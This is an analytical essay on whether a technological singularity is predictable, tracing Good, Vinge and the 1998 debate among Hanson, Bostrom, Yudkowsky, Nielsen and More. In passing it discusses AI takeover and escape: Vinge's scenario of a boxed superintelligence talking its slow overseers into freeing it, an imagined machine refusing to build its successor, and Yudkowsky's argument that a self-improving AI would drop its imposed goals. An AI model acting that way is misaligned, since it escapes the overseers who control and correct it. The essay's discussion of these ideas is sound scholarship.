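# How predictable a technological singularity is, and whether assuming human-like AI matters

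## The claim that the future after a singularity cannot be known, 1965–1993

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes very fast. Most accounts of it involve an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI systems. The expected result is superintelligence, a system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Writers often merge these ideas. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, uses both "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. It helps to keep the terms separate because machines could also surpass human intelligence through the steady work of human engineers, without AI systems improving AI systems.

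Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, did the most to popularise the word "singularity". He also claimed that people living before the event cannot know what comes after it. In mathematics, as Vinge (2005) explained in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, a singularity is a place where some regular behaviour breaks down, and nothing has to become infinite there. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly. Neither meaning implies that what lies beyond the singularity is unknowable, so that claim needs a separate argument.

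The idea that machines might surpass people is older than the term "singularity". Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Later in the 1950s, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of technology approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, made the connection between intelligent machines and runaway progress.

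### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the argument in a few sentences near the start of a long paper, most of which concerns memory and meaning in the brain. It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
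2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

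The third step follows from the definition, but the fourth does not, although Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that can design a better machine might make it only slightly better, or take a long time over it, and each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Economists and AI researchers later developed growth equations that address this gap in the argument. Good considered a different obstacle, taken from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

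Good expected the outcome to transform society in an "unimaginable" way, but he described the first ultraintelligent machine in some detail. It would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, with many units working in parallel. It would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, and would be very good at using ordinary language. He thought Man would probably build this first machine "in his own image". He did not try to predict the design of later machines, because ultraintelligent machines would design them all, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

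Sixty years later, Good's guesses about design look remarkably accurate. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large artificial neural networks that run on highly parallel hardware, handle language well and learn partly through reinforcement, though they don't connect their artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters, as he suggested they might. His dates were much less accurate. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, and he was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, a speed that processors reached around 2000. As a single case, this is only weak evidence against the view that people could predict everything else if they knew what kind of AI was coming.

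### Vinge's argument for an opaque wall

By his own later account, Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He published the idea in *Omni* in January 1983, in a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. There he compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" and predicted that the world would pass far beyond human understanding. He made the full argument ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He did not list its premises, but they can be reconstructed.

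Vinge's argument begins with the expectation that technology will soon produce minds greater than human ones. He named four routes: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that a person and a computer count as one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, and his main evidence was that hardware had improved steadily for several decades. He acknowledged that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude, and a singularity might never happen. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint with notes from 2003, Vinge (2013) added the objection he had come to find strongest, that people may never manage to organise such powerful hardware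 into a superhuman mind. He expressed this as a half-serious law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential progress in chips would yield only steady progress in programs.

Vinge's next premise is that greater minds, if they arrive, will replace people as the drivers of progress and make it much faster. He supports this with a comparison from evolution. Animals can adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. People can try out variations in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speed would open up a comparable gap between themselves and people. They could also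 create still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale, which is Good's loop.

The third premise is that those minds would no more be humankind's tools than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge thought Good had missed this when he described the ultraintelligent machine as an invention for human use. Vinge saw the rise of humankind among the animals as the closest precedent for the change.

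Vinge's argument that the future is unknowable also needs a premise he left mostly implicit, that a lesser mind cannot foresee what a far greater mind will think of. He came nearest to stating it in a 2001 interview, where he said that the future would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us". If that is right, and if the greater minds' inventions and decisions shape the world, people cannot say beforehand what that world will be like. Vinge gave the writer Kevin Kelly a shorter, blunter version, reproduced by Elon University, in which he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

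The 1993 paper's only direct evidence for this last step is the experience of science-fiction writers. Vinge reported that the more carefully they extrapolated from existing technology, the more they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Writers had once set such stories millions of years ahead, but now they found that the unknowable began soon. A novelist, however, needs characters with intelligible motives, scenes and a plot. The writers' inability to supply these shows that a detailed picture of the future was out of reach, but leaves open whether general statements about it were possible.

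Vinge himself made several general predictions about minds after the singularity. He expected them to communicate at widely varying bandwidths, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to leave niches where automation of human-level ability would still be useful. He considered human extinction possible and thought that some notions of ethics would still apply. Three years later, in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, Vinge (1996) called the post-human world "beyond human knowing" but also sketched it, using bacteria and business corporations as models. He observed that both compete in ways that let the losers' knowledge survive, and thought superhuman minds with loose boundaries between them might do the same. In practice, then, he treated the future as partly knowable, and by 1998 he was also making a milder claim, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable".

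### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge's argument gives two reasons why the future would be hard to foresee: the minds shaping it would be strange, and progress would be very fast. He expected developments that people had placed a million years away to arrive within a century. If a thousand years of progress at the old rate fit into ten, forecasting ten years ahead would be as hard as forecasting a thousand used to be, even if every inventor were an ordinary human who worked quickly.

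Vinge made a closely related distinction. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that runs very fast, and "strong superhumanity" for something more than greater speed, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. He implied that it would not, and that the dog might surprise us only if someone also cleverly rewired its mind.

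The weak kind appears in Vinge's argument that people could not keep a superintelligence locked up. He compared its situation to being confined to your house with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. At that ratio, a year of your thinking takes about half a minute of their time, and a few weeks of their time give you tens of thousands of years. Vinge had little doubt that you would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He made this fairly confident forecast about a superhuman mind by putting himself in its place. He never said that a world of fast human-like minds would be partly understandable, but he reasoned about such minds as though they were. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence relied on this weak model, and thought better guesses would come from considering the strong one, where picturing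 oneself in the machine's position no longer helps.

Speed alone does not explain the most distinctive part of the unpredictability Vinge described in 1993. That part already depended on AI being unlike us. This is awkward for his case, because his evidence that AI would be so different was an analogy with dogs and chimpanzees, and he had no example of an artificial mind, human-like or not.

### What Vinge predicted, and how it stands

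The 1993 paper contains more checkable forecasts than its reputation suggests. Vinge gave calendar dates for the most famous one because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years. The dates remain in the 2003 notes.

| What Vinge expected in 1993 | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years; he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. | The thirty years ran out in 2023 without it. AI systems now outperform the best people in some intellectual fields, though not in nearly all, and the window has four years to run. |
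| If no singularity was on its way, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. | Processor clock speeds stalled around 2005, but total computing power kept growing through parallel chips. The warning sign did not appear. |
| Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work and bring true technological unemployment. | AI does a large share of the work in programming and a growing share in other skilled occupations. Mass unemployment has not followed. |
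| Amplifying human intelligence would very likely be a much easier road than pure AI. | Wrong so far. AI has advanced much further than brain interfaces or biological enhancement. |
| The Internet, as a combination of people and machines, might reach the singularity before anything else. | It did not, but its text became a main source of training material for language models. |
| The idea would loom larger until it became a commonplace. | Largely right. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity". |
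| The decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it. | Events have not yet tested this. |

Vinge did better at predicting when the singularity would come than how. His 25-year window was wide but informative in 1993, when many people thought that such machines were centuries away or impossible, and it could still turn out right. His forecast that people and computers would merge before computers pulled ahead alone has held up poorly. His prediction of a sudden arrival, in the last row, can be checked only when it is too late to use, as can everything he said about life after the singularity.

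Vinge returned to his hardware test in 2007, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He described a world in which Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, fails although physics still leaves room for improvement. Software falls short, nobody can design better machines, and people end up with superb entertainment and huge databases that no program can properly exploit. To his credit, this scenario makes the singularity something that evidence could count against. It also shows how much of the future he believed he could predict from pre-singularity trends.

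### Four things one might predict

Vinge was fairly sure when the singularity would happen but said he did not know what would follow, so "unpredictable" does not fully describe even his own position. Predictability is better judged separately for four questions: when machines surpass human intelligence, how fast progress goes once they do, what the AI systems do, and what the world becomes.

Forecasters have more ordinary evidence about the date of a singularity than about its other features, because they can use trends in hardware, spending and performance. Its speed is harder to predict. In the 2003 notes, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades and perhaps more than a century. He believed that people could plan and experiment their way through a soft takeoff, but that a hard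 one would be more like an avalanche. A forecaster could therefore be right about the year without knowing whether a government would have a week or a generation to respond.

The state of the world depends on what AI systems do, but also on how people, companies and governments react, on how many AI systems there are, and on physical limits. It is easy to confuse what AI systems do with what the world becomes, because in most stories about superintelligence the machine succeeds at whatever it tries to do. If a bank buys an AI trader whose individual trades no one can anticipate, its staff may still foresee quite accurately that the human traders will lose their jobs. And even if an AI predictably answered every question truthfully and did nothing else, no one could deduce from this what a billion people would do with the answers.

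The wall argument applies mainly to what the AI would do and what the world would then be like. Vinge estimated the date by extrapolation, and he thought the transition would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution.

### Three meanings of "human-like"

The phrase "human-like AI" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to any of three resemblances. An AI might share human motives, such as the wish for freedom, status or company. It might have human strengths and weaknesses, finding the same things easy or hard as people do. Or it might need about as much computation as a human brain. A brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. It would have the person's motives and abilities, but other machines could combine the three features in any way. Good already noted in his 1965 paper that computers calculate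 faster and more reliably than people do, but that people have better imaginations.

Both Good and Vinge used the computing sense to judge feasibility. Good estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. But he thought a machine made of reliable parts might need fewer operations than a brain, which has to work with unreliable ones. Vinge thought it probably foolish to expect human-level AI before computers had the raw power of a brain, and he based much of his confidence about the date on estimates that they soon would. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected computers to reach that power in ten to forty years.

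Vinge's claim that the future after a singularity cannot be known depends on AI having abilities unlike ours. His story about the prisoner in the house assumes human motives, since the prisoner gets out only because a person would want to. He could assume both without contradiction, because AI can resemble us in motives and not in abilities. But anyone who stops picturing AI as a human mind has to say which resemblance they are giving up, because each affects prediction differently. If AI's computing needs are unlike ours, Vinge's date loses much of its basis. If its motives are unlike ours, the forecast that the prisoner escapes needs a new argument. And if its strengths and weaknesses are unlike ours, the jobs that are easy for people are no guide to which jobs machines will take first.

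### How much one unknown matters

The claim that unpredictability comes mainly from our ignorance of what AI will be like compares that unknown with others. One can make the comparison precise by asking how much, on average, learning the answer to each unknown would reduce the uncertainty about some outcome.

Take an event that either happens or does not, for instance a tenfold acceleration of technological progress before some date. If its probability is p, its variance, a standard measure of uncertainty, is p(1 − p). That is greatest when p is 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. The share of uncertainty resolved by an unknown is then

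share resolved = 1 − (average variance after learning the answer) ÷ (variance before).

Suppose, as an invented example, that the event has probability 0.5, so its variance is 0.25. Two types of AI are equally likely, and learning which one is coming would move the probability to 0.6 or 0.4. Either way, the variance would fall to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which resolves 4% of the uncertainty. Now consider the returns to research, meaning the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. If this number is above 1, progress can feed itself. Suppose the returns are equally likely to be high or low, and learning which would move the probability to 0.85 or 0.15. The variance would fall to 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, which resolves 49% of the uncertainty. For anyone with these beliefs, the returns to research, not the type of AI, are the main source of unpredictability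 for this event. The share of uncertainty resolved grows with the square of the shift in probability, so a shift of 0.35 resolves about twelve times as much as a shift of 0.1, though it is only three and a half times as large.

The result applies to one target, so an unknown that hardly affects the date could still be the main influence on what the world becomes. It also depends on current beliefs, since learning an answer that everyone already expects resolves little. The shares of different unknowns also don't have to add up to the share resolved by learning them all. They do in the example if the two unknowns are independent and their effects simply add, so that learning both resolves 53%. But if an event happens only when two coin tosses match, learning one toss resolves nothing, even though learning both resolves everything. The type of AI may well interact with other unknowns in this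 way. It may also help to determine the returns to research, in which case some of the 49% would be due to the type of AI.

The share is an average over possible answers, and a particular answer can leave a forecaster less certain than before. By Vinge's reasoning, our forecasts of what the coming machines will do should narrow if we learn that they will be fast minds of human quality, and widen if we learn that they will be strongly superhuman.

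## The 1998 debate over whether anything could be predicted

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized a discussion of Vinge's singularity claim because he thought conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it. He asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) contains comments from thirteen people, including Hanson himself, and Vinge's reply. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would let humans exceed their biological limits.

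I. J. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky received invitations to write commentaries, but none of them did. Most of the commentators already took radical technological change seriously, so their broad agreement that superhuman machines were possible is weak evidence. But it kept the discussion on prediction. Vinge remarked that his critics elsewhere usually doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. The commentators mostly accepted that someone could, and disputed his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

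### Three claims under one word

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, separated three claims that people made about the singularity. His commentary was later reprinted with seven others in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013). Verticality is the claim that there will be a moment when technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that superhuman AI will be created. Unpredictability is the claim that there is a moment beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but the first two could come true without the third. Bostrom doubted the third and regretted that some people had made it part of the definition of the singularity.

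Bostrom pointed out how strong the claim is. It implies that nothing can be known about the world after the singularity, so anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the event go well. This consequence is unwelcome, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* draws the opposite lesson, that people must act before they reach the point where prediction fails. It draws on the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who described situations so finely balanced, like a loosened rock on a mountainside, that nobody can foresee the outcome. But someone standing on a watershed, another of Maxwell's examples, can see both valleys and may prefer one. If nobody could know anything about either valley, there would be no reason to push toward one of them. The case for urgency therefore needs a milder unpredictability than the one Bostrom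 attacked.

The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg distinguished three meanings of "singularity", which the Australian writer Damien Broderick reported. In a "Transcension", people become something completely different and unknowable. Sandberg thought this the most dangerous version because people used it to end discussion, much as believers do when they attribute an event to the will of God. An "Inflexion Point" is where an S-shaped curve of progress stops getting steeper and begins to level off. Prediction should eventually get easier after that point, because change slows down. A "Wall" or "Prediction Horizon" is the date after which events become too strange for us to predict or understand. Vinge accepted the Wall as part of what he had meant.

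The AI researcher Alexander Chislenko preferred to call the limit of prediction a "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on where the observer stands. He thought the future was already unpredictable in 1998 for most people, who had never tried to model how civilisation changes. On the mailing list, Vinge resisted the word "horizon" because it suggests one person walking on and seeing further, whereas he expected a change more like that from a four-cell embryo to a child. Those living after such a change might understand their world, but that would not help anyone trying to predict it beforehand.

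### Goldfish, insects and universal computers

Vinge had said that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson objected that this treats understanding as a single scale, on which a creature cannot understand anything far above it. He thought the important division was between minds that can form and communicate abstract ideas and minds that cannot. Theories of language, logic and computation draw a similar line between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and much more restricted ones. On this view, goldfish cannot understand us because they have no abstract understanding of anything. People can think abstractly, so they could understand even far more capable minds in outline. When one person cannot understand something alone, a group often can, as groups already manage systems that no member fully understands.

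Hanson cited as evidence how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious study. That supports his claim, which was only about general principles, but it helps less with predicting particulars. Someone may understand exactly how a chess program searches for moves and still be unable to predict its next one. So Hanson expected the future to fade gradually into "a fog of possibilities, as usual". His argument works against the claim that the future is "completely unknowable", but it doesn't establish how far ahead anyone can predict.

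Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, took the animal analogy more seriously and reached a different conclusion. In a post to the list, he argued that insects probably understand nothing in our sense, but their instincts contain a working model of the world that includes humans in as much detail as an insect needs. Butterflies flee large animals, for example, and some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived around humans. By the same reasoning, we might be like ants compared with the new minds and still correctly predict a few simple things about them.

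The butterfly's rule in Finney's analogy works on people because people resemble the other large animals that its ancestors had to escape, and natural selection tuned the rule over a very long time. We would lack that advantage with superhuman minds. Insects had no instinct to protect them from pesticides or the draining of a marsh. The analogy therefore supports prediction only where superhuman minds behave like something already familiar.

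Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, used the theory of computation to argue that people could follow the thoughts of any mind, given enough time and data. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a universal Turing machine can imitate any other. A person with pencil and paper can act as a universal one. He therefore thought a superhuman mind would differ from ours only as a computer with a large memory differs from one with a small memory. Any computer differs in kind from a wristwatch, but he saw no reason to believe in another such step above us.

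Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer who was trying to design a self-improving AI, thought this was mathematically wrong. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he imagined a process that no Turing machine with fewer than a quintillion (10¹⁸) states can reproduce. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. Even if each synapse could stand for one state, the brain would be ten thousand times too small to represent the whole process, let alone notice patterns in it. A patient person could carry out the steps without understanding them, just as a trained dog could move the machine's symbols around.

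This reply succeeds against Sullivan's general claim, because following a procedure is not the same as understanding it. Following it would also be slow, which makes forecasting harder. At one step per second, a person would need about 32 years to follow one second of a machine that takes a billion steps per second. Sullivan allowed for something like this, conceding that beings who thought a thousand times faster than we do might swamp us.

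Yudkowsky then conceded that the behaviour people could observe from outside might still follow a few simple rules that anyone can understand, and said he might even bet on it. This concession matters more for prediction, because we could then understand a mind's effects on the world without understanding its inner workings.

### Ruling futures out

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who helped found the field of quantum computing, began by arguing that a prediction need not be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a high probability that he would. Nielsen considered a future predictable to the extent that we have grounds for giving different outcomes different probabilities.

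By that standard, total unpredictability is almost impossible. It would require assigning equal probabilities to all futures, and those probabilities depend on how the futures are divided. If "humans survive" and "humans die out" are equally likely, survival has a probability of one half. If survival is divided into three kinds and all four outcomes are equally likely, it has a probability of three quarters. Nobody can assign equal probabilities under both descriptions. But the standard is also very low. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.55 meets it, although the variance is then 0.2475, only 1% below the 0.25 of complete indecision. Nielsen's definition therefore refutes the claim that we can predict nothing, but it also allows forecasts that are nearly useless.

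His method was to rule out possible futures. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no machine will do either. In 1982 two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts physicists had known since the 1920s. Such results show limits on future technology without showing what the technology will be, and people can keep finding more of these results without new physics.

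Nielsen's third example came from computer science. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, the task is to find the output of a logic circuit that has a short description but may be astronomically large when written out. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can solve it efficiently, so even modest cases soon require more time and memory than anyone could supply. Nielsen claimed the same for quantum computers, which no one had proved at the time. This error doesn't undermine his method, but the method can reliably rule something out only when a proven theorem supports the exclusion.

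Vinge had once suggested that after a singularity, any goal that people could state and objectively measure would be attainable. He accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain unattainable. But the futures people care most about, including human extinction and universal prosperity, are all well within the laws of physics. Nielsen admitted that the limits he had found were "arguably not so interesting". He was also unsure whether anyone could say much about how political and economic institutions would develop, since forecasters had found that hard even in the society they knew.

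Nielsen had a separate reason to expect some continuity. Vinge's argument assumes that superhuman AI will take over every area in which people care about being dominant, which Nielsen thought far from certain. Richard Feynman, one of the ablest physicists of his century, never ran for president, and humans and bacteria can both claim to dominate the Earth without competing for the same position. If AI systems occupied a niche that people hardly use, the rest of human life would stay as predictable as before. Vinge found this plausible and imagined that the most capable minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, for its higher data rates, but he added that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck on Earth with humans.

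Mitchell Porter suggested keeping track of the scenarios by listing the questions on which they differ, giving each question an axis, and thinking through each cell, or combination of answers. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 cells. Each question that physics or mathematics settles removes half of the remaining cells, though not necessarily half of the probability.

### Predicting the makers' values

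Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would begin to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if several independent agents competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict part of their behaviour.

Bostrom gave the reasoning behind the first forecast in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), an essay he was still revising in September 1998. He argued that a civilisation a few hundred years ahead of ours could probably build machines that copy themselves in a natural environment. Colonising space with such machines would take few resources, and there is a "significant probability" that the civilisation would choose to send them out. Bostrom used this argument to sharpen the old puzzle of why no aliens have reached us. A modest probability is enough for that purpose, because if a hundred civilisations each had a 10%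 chance of colonising space, at least one almost certainly would. But a forecast that one particular civilisation would do so would still have only a 10% chance of being right. The 1998 prediction therefore requires a reason to think that a superintelligence would want to expand, and Bostrom did not give one in his commentary.

His more ambitious proposal was the "track hypothesis". It goes roughly like this:

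1. People will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so can influence what these minds value.
2. A superintelligence will not change its most fundamental values.
3. Its technology will give it great power to make the world fit those values.
4. Each value has some state of the world that realises it most fully, and the world will move towards the state that matches the winning value.

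If all this holds, a forecaster can ask what the machine's makers will want instead of trying to work out what the machine will think. Bostrom expected a fairly small number of plausible answers, each defining a "track" that events would follow to its end. He argued that even if sufficiently intelligent humans must revolt and choose a worthier purpose, a superintelligence need not, because it might not have a human psychology. It might devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build such a machine.

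The hypothesis depends on four conditions. The makers must give the machine the values they intend, and Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake would break the link. Those values must last. No rival can be strong enough to steer the world toward a different outcome. And the makers' wishes must be definite enough to have a best possible outcome, which is doubtful for a company or government whose members want conflicting things. As an invented example, if each condition had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold about 41% of the time.

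Even then, forecasters would have to know who the makers would be. Of the companies leading the field in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist in 1998, and Google incorporated two days before the open discussion began.

Bostrom also acknowledged limits to such predictions. We might know that a superintelligence aimed to produce as much pleasure as possible, but not know which arrangement of matter would do so. Or we might know the arrangement but have no idea what it would be like to live in it. He conceded that in this last sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but denied that this would stop us from usefully predicting much of what they do.

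Yudkowsky rejected the second step. He argued that a machine that repeatedly redesigns itself could permanently lose a goal its programmers had imposed without reasons, whereas it would keep rediscovering goals that follow from reasons. He gave an 85% chance that, above some level of intelligence, reasoned goals always replace imposed ones, at least in AI systems that humans could design. The argument requires that reason alone can discover some goals, but Yudkowsky admitted that morality might be arbitrary, in which case the machine would have no reasoned goal to replace the imposed one.

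Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky assumed that the machine would have human motives, but they drew opposite conclusions about how predictable it would be. Bostrom argued that a mind without human restlessness would keep its original purpose, which made its future easier to predict. Yudkowsky thought it would discard whatever purpose people had given it and adopt another, and he said he had no idea what that would be.

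### Assumptions that might not survive

Yudkowsky also had a broader argument for unknowability, which he called the "simplicity barrier" to distinguish it from the problem of minds too complex to grasp. When people ask how a singularity will change the world, they imagine the present world with some changes and assume, without thinking about it, that the rest stays the same. Yudkowsky traced these default assumptions to evolution, the physics of everyday objects and game theory, the study of how agents act when each one's outcome depends on the others. He believed that none of the three would remain a valid basis for prediction after a singularity, so the assumptions that depend on them would fail too.

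Yudkowsky compared remaking the world after a singularity to programming. A programmer with a small insight edits the code, while one with a large insight may delete hundreds of kilobytes and start again. He argued that a superintelligence, with far more control and no boredom, would have no reason to patch the old world when it could build a new one from nothing. He proposed testing any forecast about life after the singularity by asking whether the forecaster could explain the argument to an AI that starts as a blank slate, with none of our assumptions.

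The test is useful, and many predictions fail it, including most of those about jobs, families or nations. Nielsen's limits pass, because a theorem about copying quantum states does not depend on any assumption about human life. Yudkowsky remarked of physics that a basketball in flight wastes an enormous amount of potential computation, which a superintelligence would put to better use. There would then be no basketballs, but the laws of motion would still hold. The commentators disagreed about game theory. Broderick named it, with physics, as one of the few guides that might still hold, and Bostrom relied on something close to it. Yudkowsky answered that there might be no competition, no scarcity, or only one agent. If he was right, game theory would still be true but would not apply to anything.

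His own forecasts were more specific than "beyond our comprehension" suggests. He thought humanity's fate would depend on three questions: whether the new minds need our atoms, whether they consider us valuable, and whether they would upgrade us without our consent. If they need our atoms and don't value us, we die. If they value us and would insist on upgrading us, we become like them. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, so he knew roughly what the possible outcomes were but couldn't say which was likely.

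Yudkowsky acknowledged that much depended on the kind of mind that arrived first. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, a post to the mailing list, he wrote that his conclusions about self-improving AI would be "totally irrelevant" if the singularity came through improvements to human brains. In another post in the same thread, he said the dispute came down either to the dynamics of a specific AI, which people could argue about (though nobody had one in 1998), or to battling analogies, which they could not resolve.

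### A surge through slow institutions

Max More, a philosopher and co-founder of the Extropy Institute, expected human-level AI but doubted that the world would change within days or weeks of its arrival. He argued that superfast minds of human quality would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. They would also need money, equipment and the cooperation of slower people and firms to change anything physical. He noted that companies had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around the machines. The speed of change would depend on the number of superintelligences and on how far they outperformed people. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford similarly compared the limits on change to electrical resistance, which is always present in a circuit and keeps the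 current from becoming infinite.

If More was right, forecasting gets easier for reasons that depend little on how AI works internally. Institutions change slowly, economists know something about how they change, and people can watch and correct a transition that takes decades. Events so far fit his view fairly well, since AI does much of the work in programming but has not caused mass unemployment. However, he was talking about superintelligence, which has not arrived.

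The slowdown More expected depends on the new minds having to work through people. Vinge doubted that this would last and thought the minds would soon have their own infrastructure. More allowed for one such exception, in which advanced robotics and nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) arrive before superintelligence.

In his own commentary, Sandberg argued that differences between groups would stay small if new tools reached everyone quickly, but that one group could leave the others behind if inventions came faster than they spread. He thought a small group would struggle to get far ahead in everything, because modern development needs specialists from many fields. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. The United States had not been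 able to use its nuclear weapons to stop everyone else from building them, and he expected superintelligence to face competitors similarly.

His estimate assumes that the specialists are people. If AI systems could do that work, one organisation with enough computers might replace the small nation. Vinge saw this too, and wrote that one symptom of the singularity being under way would be that the best research groups were no longer short of scientists and engineers. The answer to Sandberg's question about society therefore depends partly on which skills machines acquire.

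### Vinge's reply

Vinge kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he admitted to having no "killer argument" against Hanson. He wrote that several of his reasons rested on assumptions about what such minds would be like, especially on analogies with distributed computer systems whose parts join and separate. He apologised for this, and had some reason to, because arguing from a description of these minds implies that we already know a little about them.

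Vinge also said that a more level-headed view had become increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. The self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person. Beneath it, a vast unconscious organisation would sort and connect information, so that the creature would seem "a lot like a human" with extraordinarily good intuition. He found this fairly easy to imagine. Sullivan thought that large companies already worked this way, with a human chief executive who bases decisions on more analysis than any one person could perform. The comparison also suggests a limit on prediction, because someone who knows an executive's character well can still fail to predict a decision if they haven't seen the reports.

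In his reply, Vinge described what would show whether the world was heading for a singularity or for a long stagnation in software. If programmers went on specifying exactly what each system does, he would bet on stagnation. If the most powerful systems began to come from non-deterministic, biological methods, he thought a singularity was likely, and that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe those systems in animal terms. Neural networks that learn their behaviour from data began to beat hand-designed programs at recognising images in 2012, fourteen years later, and they now dominate AI. The shift in methods that Vinge described has happened, but whether it will lead to a singularity is still unsettled.

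The reply satisfied Hanson that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He wrote on 7 September that they still disagreed about timing. Most thoughtful people, he said, would agree that our descendants in a billion years might be very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI, because computers can run simulations faster than brains can. Hanson objected that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and that computers had become enormously faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney suggested that computers might so far have supplied too little of the world's thinking to make a difference, but neither he nor Hanson had an equation that could settle the matter.

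Vinge then ranked his scenarios. He put a very sudden takeoff first and a future without a singularity second, in which people never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come when superhuman minds did, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast.

### Where each speaker put the unpredictability

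| Speaker | Main source of unpredictability | How much depends on the kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Minds with capacities and boundaries unlike ours, and the speed of change | Most of it; a mind with a human-sized self would be fairly imaginable |
| Yudkowsky | The loss of the assumptions on which human forecasts rest | Nearly all of it; his detailed forecasts cover only self-improving AI |
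| Bostrom | Which values the makers have, and what would fulfil them | Much, but only through the AI's values |
| Hanson | The ordinary range of possibilities, and the rate of growth | Some; the general nature of other minds is open to study |
| More | How many superintelligences there are, and how fast institutions absorb them | Little, while AI has to work through people |
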